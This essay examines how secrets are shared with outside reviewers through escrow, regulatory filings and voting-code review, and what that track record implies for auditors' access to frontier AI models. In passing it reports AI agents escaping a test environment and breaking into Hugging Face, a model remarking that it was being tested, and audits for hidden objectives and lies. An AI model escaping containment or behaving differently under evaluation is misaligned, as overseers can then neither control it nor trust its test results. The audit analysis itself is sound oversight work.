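# Confidential disclosure to outside reviewers: its track record, and what it implies for auditors' access to AI models

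## What auditors want to see, and how secrets are shared with outsiders

Confidential disclosure is the practice of showing a valuable secret to chosen outsiders, under rules about how they may use it and what they may publish. Software makers deposit source code with escrow agents, drug and chemical firms file formulas with regulators, voting-machine vendors open their code to examiners, and governments share classified material with contractors. A standing arrangement like this is called a confidential disclosure regime. The owner is the company or government whose secret it is, and the reviewer is the outsider who examines it. A reviewer who examines an AI developer or its model is usually called an auditor.

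Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, are now working out their own rules for outside access. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. In response, an open letter backed by computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Amodei also said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the discussions said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026).

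Many safety claims concern things that customers can't see by using a public chatbot, such as whether the company followed its own rule for approving a release, left unfavourable test results out of its report, or runs a more dangerous version of the model internally. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an audit that rests on a few weeks of queries and the company's own statements misses gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed training runs, and any deliberate concealment.

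Developers worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs in order to judge risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. This overlap seems hard to avoid. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that, resources aside, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them in advance can train a model to pass them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a way to run a test that keeps the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

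### What there is to see inside a model

A language model is a very large calculation. It turns a prompt into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives with a set of weights. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Anyone who has them, along with suitable software and hardware, can run the model without the developer's permission or safety filters. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next, and they differ with every prompt. After the last layer, the model produces a raw score for each possible next word or piece of a word, which the software converts into a probability.

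A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity would change if each number in a calculation changed slightly. In training, that quantity is the model's error L, and each weight w takes a small step in the direction that reduces L, becoming w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. An auditor can instead keep the weights fixed and use gradients to find which changes to the prompt would push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples, which changes its weights. Training details are the data, code, methods and internal test results behind the model. They would spare a competitor many failed experiments, although nobody can run them as they can run weights.

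Auditors sort access by how much of this they can use. Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and seeing its outputs. It suits questions about outputs, such as whether a hiring classifier gives two groups different average scores. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, measured the gap between groups in each, and had simulated auditors estimate it. The outputs contained nearly all the information the audit needed. With a reasonably large analysis model, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

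Grey-box access adds limited internals, such as output probabilities or some activations. It can help auditors check whether the developer is passing on the model's real answers. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest from swapped answers. Detectors given only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the result by 0.08 on average, and adding the activations of the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. This access also carries a risk for the model's owner. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can use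 output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

White-box access is full use of the internals, including activations, gradients and fine-tuning. An auditor with it can ask whether a model still has a dangerous ability that safety training has only suppressed, because fine-tuning on a small number of examples can bring such an ability back. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give another case, sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose the worry is that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Queries can turn up examples of pandering, but a failure to find any proves little, since nobody can try every prompt. If a classifier that reads the model's activations cannot tell which kind of user is present, that is better evidence that the model will not treat them differently.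 (It is still not proof, since a better classifier might succeed.)

An auditor can run any analysis on a model that stays on the developer's servers, without being able to copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access and reserve "white-box" for cases where the auditor could also copy the weights.

They also add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training details and how the developer deploys the model, rather than the model's internals. Auditors can use this information to find where a fault came from. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Querying a model would not have traced that material to its source. Knowing which tests the developer has already run also lets an auditor use limited time for different ones.

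Researchers disagree about what "grey-box" and "white-box" access include. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues say it requires white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, also puts training data under white-box access. Several groups have proposed numbered levels of access or assurance to standardise the terms. Until one of these schemes is widely adopted, readers can't tell from a company's announcement of a "white-box audit" what the auditor could do.

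### Four ways of sharing a secret

Owners have found four main ways to let outsiders at a secret without publishing it.

- **Deposit.** A neutral agent holds a copy, and the intended beneficiary, often a customer, can read it only after an agreed event such as the owner's bankruptcy.
- **Filing.** A regulator holds a copy, and its officials can read it in order to decide whether to approve or restrict a product.
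- **Admission.** The owner keeps the only copy, and reviewers read it on the owner's premises or through the owner's machines.
- **Vetting.** Copies go to the people or firms that need them, and anyone who has passed a background check can read whatever the task requires, a limit known as need-to-know.

The choice of method determines where the secret could be stolen. Deposit and filing create a second copy in someone else's building, so the secret is only as safe as the weaker of its two custodians. Admission avoids the second copy but lets the owner control the room, the hours and the equipment. Vetting scales to far more readers than the other methods, but it relies on each reader's conduct for years afterwards.

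Real regimes mix these approaches. The International Atomic Energy Agency, an example from Casper and colleagues, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities in person, so the facilities admit people whom an international body has selected. Financial auditors examine their clients' books under confidentiality clauses, professional standards and conflict-of-interest law. In company mergers, "clean teams" see a rival's confidential figures and stay out of the business decisions that those figures could distort. The measures now under discussion at the AI labs follow the admission model. According to Reuters, lab employees would watch embedded evaluators as they work, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time.

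### Secrecy, independence and audit quality

Three results matter in judging a regime. Secrecy means that the secret stayed with the people entitled to see it. Independence means that the reviewer could choose what to examine, reach a conclusion and report it without control by the owner or anyone else with a stake. When a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the party under review, the failure is usually called capture. Audit quality is how reliably a review finds and reports the faults that exist.

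Success on one of these does not ensure success on the others, and sometimes makes it harder. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Terms like these protect secrets well, but they limit what reviewers can find and let the owner decide how much of it the public reads.

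Company staff have the opposite problem. They can see nearly everything, but their conflict of interest gives outsiders reason to discount what they say, while outsiders without that conflict often lack the access needed to assess risk, as Brundage and colleagues observe. Hiring does not easily solve this, because the people best able to examine frontier models tend to come from the same small circle that builds them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, the evaluation group that carried out the investigation, says that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the work had ended. Nothing here suggests that the investigators went easy on OpenAI,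 but a sceptic cannot check, because the material that would settle the matter is confidential.

A safeguard for secrecy can weaken independence. An evaluator that may serve only one lab at a time will carry fewer secrets between competitors, but it will also depend more on that lab's goodwill. Moving the work to a government agency does not remove the problem. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at the US government's centre for AI testing, a division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The story raised the same question of whether evaluators are independent, in this case of the White House rather than a lab.

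An audit can fall short even when nothing leaks and nobody interferes. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the evaluation group Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo was open about this limit, but a less careful reviewer could have reported the same tests as a clean result.

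### What a track record can and cannot prove

The history of older disclosure regimes is good evidence of how they fail, but much poorer evidence of how often. Leaks make news and years of code review without a leak do not, which makes failures seem more common. Undetected thefts are never counted, which makes failures seem rarer, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Suppose that N people see a secret, a share r of them leak it, owners detect a share d of the leaks, and a share p of the detected leaks become public. The number of public leaks is then N × r × d × p, and we want to know r. With two public leaks, r is 0.002 per cent if 100,000 people had access and every leak became public. It is 2 per cent, a thousand times higher, if 1,000 people had access and only one leak in ten became public. Most owners do not publish N (the missing-denominator problem), so two public leaks are consistent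 with either rate.

A spotless record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each disclosure carried a 9.5 per cent chance of a leak, about one in twenty runs of thirty disclosures would still have no leaks. Thirty clean audits therefore cannot rule out a risk that most developers would find intolerable, even on the generous assumption that someone would have noticed any leak.

The public record for AI has wide gaps. Developers usually grant deep access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, according to Brundage and colleagues, so there is no list of who has seen what. Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for public reporting of incidents in which people misuse or exploit AI models, and they caution that the thefts and exposures they cite did not necessarily involve evaluators. The law fills few of these gaps. California's SB 53 requires frontier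 developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues say the definition is so narrow that it did not cover the Hugging Face breach. In September 2026, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI published an incident-reporting framework, which Curi points out is voluntary.

Audit quality is hard to measure for the same reason, since a review that missed a fault and a review of a sound product produce the same report. Researchers can solve this by planting faults, so that they know how many there are to find. In one such exercise, cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detectors on four language models, using replies already labelled as lies or honest answers. Access to a single hidden layer raised the detectors'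 score by 0.13 on average, and with full access and the most data the score reached 0.99. On kinds of lie absent from the detectors' training, the score averaged 0.67, and for some of those kinds more access lowered it.

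## Source-code escrow: a copy held by a third party

A business that licenses software usually gets only the executable program, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. Fixing or changing the program requires the source code, the version programmers write, which the developer normally keeps secret. If the developer goes bankrupt, the customer may be left with a program nobody can repair. Source-code escrow uses the deposit method to guard against this. A neutral agent holds a copy of the source code for the customer.

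*A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow* (Weigl, Binder and colleagues) describes the escrow process from contract to release. The customer and developer first choose an agent they both trust. The agent used to be a lawyer or notary, who often lacked the technical knowledge, and specialist firms now do the work. The three parties then agree on what the developer must deposit, which checks the deposit must pass, which events will release it and what the customer may do with it afterwards.

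A deposit should contain more than source code. Weigl and colleagues also list outside libraries and their licences, documentation, tests, design models, databases, and the compilers and settings that turn the source into a working program. Each time the developer ships an update, it should also send the agent a new deposit, which the agent checks and either stores or rejects. If the developer doesn't, the agent will be holding a version that the customer no longer uses.

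The usual release events are the developer's insolvency, its liquidation, or an unjustified refusal to maintain the software. The customer reports the event, and the agent confirms it before handing over the deposit. Insolvency is easy to confirm, but the parties may disagree about whether a refusal was unjustified. An agent who judges wrongly either gives away a trade secret or leaves a customer without the code it is entitled to. A contract can avoid some of these problems by using simpler triggers. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow* (2001), a draft agreement from the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, allowed release when the main contract ended or the depositor asked for it, and did not let disputes delay release.

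The customer also needs a licence to use what it receives. ICANN's draft granted an irrevocable, royalty-free one, but only for transitional purposes. A software customer would normally get the right to maintain the program for its own use, but would have to negotiate separately for any right to sell it.

### When the developer goes bankrupt

American bankruptcy law lets a failed company reject contracts under which both sides still have duties, which amounts to breaking them with a court's permission. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that rejecting a licence also ended the customer's rights in the licensed material (Meisler, Esteves and colleagues, 2018, *Trademarks & Section 365(n)*). On that reasoning, a customer that had arranged escrow in case its supplier failed could hold a copy of the source code when that happened and have no right to use it.

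The U.S. Congress responded with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. A customer whose licence is rejected can either treat the contract as over or keep the rights it had just before the bankruptcy for the rest of the contract's term. If it keeps them, it must continue to pay all royalties without deducting money the bankrupt company owes it. If the contract allows the customer to obtain the material "from another entity", a phrase that fits an escrow agent, the trustee who runs the bankrupt company must not stop it from doing so.

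The protection extends to agreements "supplementary" to the licence, which should include escrow agreements, according to Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009). But the bankrupt developer no longer has to perform its side of the contract. The customer therefore pays full royalties for software that it must maintain alone, using whatever the developer deposited.

### Checking that a deposit works

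Agents sell checks of increasing depth. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* gives a price for most of them.

| Check | What the agent does | Price | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confirms that the files open, and looks for passwords, encryption and viruses | Free | Missing files |
| File listing | Records each file's name, size, type and hash, a short code that changes if the file does | $295 | Whether these are the right files |
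| Deposit analysis | Reviews the documentation and source code, and looks for missing outside components | $1,095 | Faults that appear only when someone builds the program |
| Build | Compiles the program from the developer's instructions | From $2,995 | Whether the customer runs this version |
| Binary comparison | Builds the program and compares it with the customer's copy | Not listed | Whether a new team could understand the code |
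| Test plan | Sets up a working system and runs the customer's tests | By quotation | Anything outside the tests |

Binary comparison aims to establish binary equivalence, proof that the program in use came from the source code in the reviewer's hands.

The cheap checks seem to miss a lot. Iron Mountain was then a leading escrow agent, and its undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* states that over 76 per cent of the deposits sent to it for analysis were incomplete. It adds that 38 per cent had no configuration or build instructions, and that 92 per cent needed further help from the developer before they would compile.

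Iron Mountain was selling verification, so it had a reason to publish alarming figures. It also doesn't define "incomplete", which could cover anything from a missing manual to missing source code. The sample isn't random either. Customers may pay for analysis when they already suspect a problem, which would raise the rate, but developers who expect an inspection may take more care, which would lower it. The 92 per cent figure is perhaps the most worrying of the three, because the developer was still there to help, whereas after a bankruptcy its engineers may have left.

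Deposited code that compiles may still be useless to programmers who have never seen it. Weigl and colleagues built a tool to check for this. It runs the build, compares the result with the customer's copy, and flags poor documentation, unclear licences and calls to outside services. It also looks up precompiled libraries in public databases, since a developer could hide part of a program by supplying it only in compiled form.

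One of its measures is meant to identify code that a newcomer would struggle to follow. The measure is the code's cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of separate paths through it) divided by 1 + C/100, where C is the percentage of lines that are comments. Code with a complexity of 10 scores 10 with no comments and 8 if a quarter of its lines are comments. The formula counts useless comments the same as helpful ones, so it can only suggest where a human reviewer should start reading.

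They tried the tool on aTunes, an open-source music player of 81,915 lines. The program built successfully, and the result matched the released version once they used the same compiler and ignored build dates and files for other operating systems. But the tool flagged 88 files that seemed to call on something outside the program, in 71 cases a web service. Most of these calls fetched optional extras, such as information about a song, but a program that depended on such a service would stop working properly if the service closed, even if its source code was complete. They also searched by hand for a description of the program's overall design and found none. Because the test used code that was already public, it does not show how well the tool would work with a reluctant vendor.

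All these checks test whether somebody could use the code later, so code full of security holes can pass every grade in the table. Weigl and colleagues exclude bugs from escrow verification because they think the customer should find them in its own acceptance tests. An escrow agent keeps a copy for a future event, and nobody has to read it in the meantime.

### Domain-name records after RegisterFly

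ICANN applied the same method to the records of registrars, the companies that sell domain names. Those records show who owns each name. By 2001, ICANN's contracts already required registrars to deposit copies, but ICANN never put the scheme drafted that year into effect.

The consequences of this became clear in 2007. On 21 February ICANN gave notice of breach to RegisterFly, a registrar with more than 850,000 domain names, and demanded its customer records. Six days later it sent two employees to the company's offices in New Jersey. ICANN's *RegisterFly Update* (2007) records that RegisterFly refused to hand over the data, then supplied part of it in March. In May, according to ICANN, a court held the company in contempt for failing to provide the rest, and later that month another registrar, GoDaddy, agreed to take over the domain names. Thousands of them were registered through a proxy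 service, which replaces the owner's name in the public record with its own, and ICANN did not have the real owners' details.

That November, ICANN's *Implementation of Registrar Data Escrow Program* (2007) announced that it had hired Iron Mountain and would enrol every registrar within six months. By May 2013 the programme covered 99.9 per cent of names under the generic endings, such as .com, that ICANN's contracts govern, according to ICANN's *De-Accredited Registrar Transition Procedure* (2013). By then ICANN had used this procedure to move failed registrars' customers in "dozens of cases", though not all of them would have required opening the escrowed copy.

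The registrar Pheenix stopped responding to ICANN in 2020 and lost its accreditation in May 2021. Murphy (2021) reported in *Domainers at risk as EnCirca takes over deadbeat registrar's customer base* that EnCirca, the registrar that took over Pheenix's roughly 6,500 domain names, found the escrowed data "often devoid of any identifying ownership information". As at RegisterFly fourteen years earlier, many of the names had been registered through proxy services. The checks in ICANN's 2001 draft covered format, internal consistency and the number of records, so a file that gave the proxy's name in place of the owner's could have passed all of them.

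An audit can catch this before a failure. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance November 2022 Round Registrar Audit Report* (2023) found that one of the fifteen registrars examined was leaving its proxy customers' details out of its deposits. More routine problems are common. ICANN's figures show that its compliance staff opened 1,835 escrow cases between April 2025 and March 2026, ranging from 43 to 645 a month. These totals don't show how many deposits were unusable, and a single fault could generate many cases because some corporate families own hundreds of registrars.

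RegisterFly's customers suffered because no usable copy existed, and Pheenix's because the copy was incomplete. Neither case involved a theft from an escrow agent, but this is very weak evidence that agents keep secrets well, because a thief can copy a deposit and leave the original in place, and an agent who noticed would have a commercial reason to keep quiet. Iron Mountain (2007) cited an Ernst & Young audit of its security and confidentiality, which is evidence about its controls but doesn't show how many break-ins occurred. Somebody could also obtain a deposit by forging a release request. After a practice release in 2008, ICANN added a telephone check by one of its officers or lawyers.

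The escrow agent may also have a conflict of interest. One of Iron Mountain's divisions was itself a registrar, and ICANN asked the company to explain how it would handle the conflict, according to *Information regarding Data Escrow* (Nevett, 2007).

### Voting machines and the right to look

Some American states require escrow of voting-machine code and also give named people a right to read it. The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems* requires a vendor to deposit all software relevant to the system's operation, along with build scripts, documentation and a list of the programmers. The vendor's chief executive must swear that the deposit matches the machines in use. Wilful violation is a felony, and the state can impose civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation.

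Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.7. Voting systems*, as in ordinary escrow, a county receives the code if the vendor goes bankrupt or fails to repair it. But the state elections board must also have the code reviewed before it certifies a machine. State technology officials, the purchasing county and the chairs of the recognised political parties may examine the code too, and each may appoint up to three agents who are not competitors of the vendor.

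Diebold, a maker of voting machines, sued in November 2005 to escape the escrow rule. Its objection again concerned outside components. Its spokesman told Computerwoche that vendors could not supply the source code of other companies' programs inside their machines. A judge dismissed the suit. On 1 December the board nevertheless certified machines from Diebold and two other vendors without having obtained their code, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented a local campaigner in the dispute. EFF sued the board over the certifications. The court denied its motion, but EFF reported that Diebold withdrew from the state later that month because it had not made the deposit. A rival, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), said it would comply.

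Wisconsin has had a longer fight over what reviewers may say. State law requires vendors to deposit vote-counting software with the elections commission, and lets the parties to a recount examine it under a confidentiality agreement. Jill Stein's presidential campaign asked to do so after the 2016 election. The commission drew up a contract in March 2018, and ES&S then sued to make the contract forbid the campaign's experts from criticising the software, according to Ballot Access News. An appeals court ruled in April 2020 that reviewers could disclose their opinions, Hamilton Consulting reports. The software was in escrow throughout, but more than three years after the election the parties were still in court over the terms for examining it.

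### What a usable deposit of an AI model would hold

A developer could agree to deposit a language model so that investigators could examine it after an accident, even if the developer had changed or retired it by then. The deposit would have to include the weights and several other parts that investigators would need to use them.

The tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The weights work only with the numbering used in training, so with the wrong tokenizer the model would produce nonsense. A small mismatch, for instance in the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, could harm an investigation more. The model would still answer, but somewhat worse, and investigators might blame the model for a fault in the deposit.

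The configuration describes how the parts of the model fit together. An engineer could work out some of it from the weight files, such as the number of layers, but not necessarily how the model represents word order. The inference code is the software that runs the model. Public software might work instead if the model has a well-known design. If the design is unpublished, investigators could have every weight and still not know how to run the model.

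Missing safety filters would be the easiest gap to overlook. These are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen prompts and answers. The main model runs without them, so the escrowed copy would pass a simple test. Investigators would then be examining a different system from the one the public used, and might attribute to the product answers that its filters would have blocked. The same problem would arise if the copy lacked the developer's standing instructions to the model, or any search tool or filter that runs as a service on the developer's own machines, like the web services that aTunes relied on.

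Verification would also be harder than for ordinary software. EscrowTech will compile a small program from source for about $3,000. The equivalent for a frontier model would be retraining it from the original data, which would be enormously expensive and would probably produce different weights anyway because of tiny differences in the calculations. A cheaper check is to give the deposited model and the public service the same prompts, with random variation switched off as far as possible, and compare the answers. The escrow agent would have to repeat this after every update.

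A deposit that passed would also be the most attractive to steal, since a thief needs the same parts as an investigator. The developer could encrypt the weights and leave the key with someone else. Investigators would then depend on that person to provide the key, and losing it would make the deposit useless.

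## Trade secrets filed with regulators

Unlike an escrow agent, a regulator has to read what it holds to decide whether a drug or pesticide is safe. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a manufacturer must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and supply the complete formula, as Rowe explains in *Striking a Balance* (2011). A new drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes the drug's chemical formula, manufacturing process and clinical trial data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States*.

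Officials who read these files closely can correct them. When the drug company Vanda applied to sell Fanapt, a schizophrenia treatment, it proposed a dissolution specification, which sets how fast the tablet should release the drug. The FDA rejected Vanda's figure and used the company's data to suggest another, which Vanda adopted. None of the checks that escrow agents sell would have led to that correction.

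### From submission to release

A firm starts by marking the parts of its filing that it considers secret, as under the US pesticide law reproduced in ProPublica's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*. Rowe found that the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, do not rule on such claims until somebody asks to see the material. The EPA can rule earlier if it chooses. Marking too much therefore has almost no downside for a firm, but the firm can't be sure when it files that the agency will later agree.

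Trade secrets filed with a regulator can reach people outside it. Rowe notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, may pass them to contractors and consultants who accept the same confidentiality rules as its staff. The SEC may share records with anyone, at home or abroad, who shows a need and gives suitable assurances. Congress can also demand trade secrets, and a member could read a formula aloud in the chamber without legal risk, because members have immunity for what they say in debate.

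Everyone else has to use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets any person request an agency's records without giving a reason. Many requesters are competitors. Rowe cites a 1996 estimate that businesses made three-quarters of all requests.

If a request covers material that a firm may regard as secret, the EPA first refuses the request and contacts the firm, which has 15 working days to justify keeping the material secret. The agency's lawyers then make the final decision. The FDA gives a firm five working days to object and, if it rejects the objection, another five to sue. If the firm sues, the FDA withholds the documents until the case and any appeals are over. These suits are hard to win because judges defer to the agency unless its decision was arbitrary or unlawful. Rowe adds that a firm may never learn which official made the decision, or whether that person knew anything about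 trade secrets.

### What the law promises

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets they learn at work, unless another law authorises it. Offenders can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must be removed from their jobs. The owner of the secret cannot sue under the Act, but can ask a court to overturn an agency's decision to release information on the grounds that it violates the Act.

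Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and other confidential business information. By itself, the exemption only permits an agency to withhold material. But the Justice Department's *FOIA Guide 2004 Edition* (2004) explains that the Trade Secrets Act generally forbids the release of material that falls within Exemption 4. The definition of "confidential" therefore determines what officials must withhold as well as what they may withhold.

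In 2019 the Supreme Court broadened that definition. A newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the government for each grocer's food stamp revenue, and a trade group, the Food Marketing Institute, fought the release. The court voted six to three to drop the older test's requirement that publishing the information would cause the firm substantial competitive harm, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) quotes the new rule, which treats information as confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The words "at least" leave open whether a firm could win without the assurance.

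The Constitution adds a right to compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a pesticide law that let the EPA disclose some of the company's research data and use them in judging competitors' products. The court accepted that the data were property. It held that disclosing them without payment was an unconstitutional taking if the law guaranteed their confidentiality when Monsanto filed them. Otherwise, the company had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and no claim. Rowe notes that the court refused to count the Trade Secrets Act as a guarantee of confidentiality.

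The first version of any filing rule is therefore important. If a government asked AI developers to file their training details under a broad guarantee of secrecy, and later decided to make some of them public, it might have to compensate the developers for everything it had already collected. A rule that listed from the start what officials could publish would avoid this, although developers would probably resist it more.

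Compensation also arrives too late to protect the secret. Once a formula is public, a court cannot make it secret again, and competitors who did nothing wrong to obtain it can use it.

### Releases by mistake

From August 2000 to January 2001, the FDA's website displayed trade secrets that Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals had filed in its application for Unithroid, a thyroid drug. The company demanded $1.3 billion from the FDA, whose annual budget was about $1.7 billion, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic Unithroid approval* (2002). The company said it had laid off 22 employees and its partner had destroyed drums of the drug worth up to $33 million, according to Hall Approved's *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*.

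It is hard to tell how much of this damage came from the leak. According to the appeals court's opinion, reproduced by Cetient, the FDA had also extended a deadline, which let rivals keep selling unapproved versions for three years after the agency approved Unithroid. The company blamed both the leak and the extension for its losses. In 2005 the court ruled that the government's immunity did not stop the company from bringing its trade-secret claim.

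The FDA once accidentally sent the formula for Halcion, a sleeping pill, to a prisoner who said the drug had made him break the law. The drug's manufacturer, Upjohn, obtained a court order forbidding him to sell the formula to a competitor. This leak was easier to contain because it had one known recipient, whereas a court could not have issued a useful order against everyone who had visited a website over five months.

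Rowe lists similar errors at other agencies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission posted a gas company's confidential information on a public system, the EPA gave one organisation's trade secrets to an environmental group, and the FTC accidentally revealed the grocery chain Whole Foods' secrets during a lawsuit. None of these errors required dishonesty or skilled theft, and they are among the more preventable failures because a second person could check a document before it goes online.

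Regulators can also reveal confidential information by asking questions. Vanda sued after the FDA reviewed generic versions of Fanapt and of Hetlioz, its drug for a sleep disorder. It alleged that officials had steered the generic manufacturers towards the dissolution specifications in Vanda's files. It also alleged that, by asking the manufacturers for data on impurities and on the size of the drug's crystals, officials had revealed that these mattered.

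Vanda lost in January 2025, and its appeal was still pending in late November 2026. The court held that the FDA had devised some of the specifications itself, so the government could not have taken them from Vanda, and that Vanda had already disclosed the other information in a patent application. An agency that passed on a company's own unpublished work could not rely on either reason.

An AI auditor who works for several developers could cause the same problem without breaking any rule about documents. After seeing an unusual training method at one company, the auditor might ask the next company whether it had tried anything similar. Redaction would not prevent this. Limiting each evaluator to one lab, as the labs have proposed, would prevent it, but auditors would lose the comparisons that help them ask good questions.

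### Theft and insider trading

In early December 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, which was then assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. By 12 January 2021 some of the stolen documents were on the internet (Oakes, 2021, *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack*). The agency traced the breach to a single computer application.

The thieves had altered some of what they published, and the agency said they did so deliberately (Mezher, 2021, *Cyberattack*). The leak included internal emails from November about the vaccine evaluations, some of them changed in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines (The Pharma Letter, *EMA updates on cyberattack*). Zachar's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)* says the attack did not affect the approval procedure or the rollout.

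This sort of leak is hard for a regulator to answer. The most convincing way to expose a doctored email is to publish the original, but the original may contain information the agency has promised to protect. The same problem would arise if someone stole and altered an audit report on an AI model, and readers who distrusted the developer might believe the altered version.

Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, had access through his job to the agency's password-protected system for tracking drug applications. Between July 2006 and March 2011 he used it to trade shares in the companies whose drugs were under review, according to the Justice Department's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to 60 Months in Prison for Insider Trading*. He bought shares when he saw good news and bet against them when he saw bad news, making profits and avoiding losses worth $3,776,152 in total.

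As a safeguard, the FDA required Liang to file a form every year listing any investment worth more than $1,000 and any source of income above $200. He left out his trading, including about $1.04 million that he made in 2009, and he traded through accounts belonging to relatives and acquaintances. The SEC's market-abuse unit referred the case to prosecutors. A declaration of interests depends on people admitting their conflicts, so finding hidden ones takes outside evidence, such as trading records.

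Liang's case also shows that someone can abuse a confidential review without taking a formula. He traded on information about the likely outcome of a review, some of which the FDA had produced itself. Trading gave him a financial interest in his own agency's decisions, which threatened its independence as well as its secrecy, although the offences he admitted did not include tampering with a review. An AI evaluator who learned early that a listed company's model had failed a safety test could also trade on that result without copying any weights.

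Secrets can also leak before they reach the regulator, so companies that worry about a regulator's security should probably worry about their own advisers as well. Justin Chen reviewed draft filings at a private firm that helps companies submit documents to EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system. He used the drafts to trade in the shares of 13 companies as part of a $2.3 million scheme and was sentenced to 27 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Employee of Securities Filing Agent Sentenced to 27 Months in Prison*.

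### How often filings leak

One of the few available estimates of how many trade secrets a regulator holds comes from chemicals regulation. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Takes Some Trade Secret Wraps off of Chemical Identity* (2010) reports that the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, found companies were keeping the identities of a fifth of the 84,000 chemicals in commerce secret. That is about 17,000 secrets at the EPA, not counting pesticide formulas or other filings. In 2011 Rowe counted four lawsuits over the EPA's disclosure of trade secrets, about one for every 4,000 of those chemicals.

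The ratio is rough. It leaves out leaks that no firm noticed or thought worth a lawsuit, and it includes some disputes unrelated to this list of chemicals, such as Monsanto's, which concerned disclosures that the law allowed.

A low rate of clerical error is also not a guide to how often a regulator would lose an AI model's weights. Most of these chemical identities would interest a few competitors, whereas the weights of a frontier model could attract foreign intelligence services. The error rate is little evidence of how an agency would cope with an attacker of that kind.

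### Claims of secrecy that go too far

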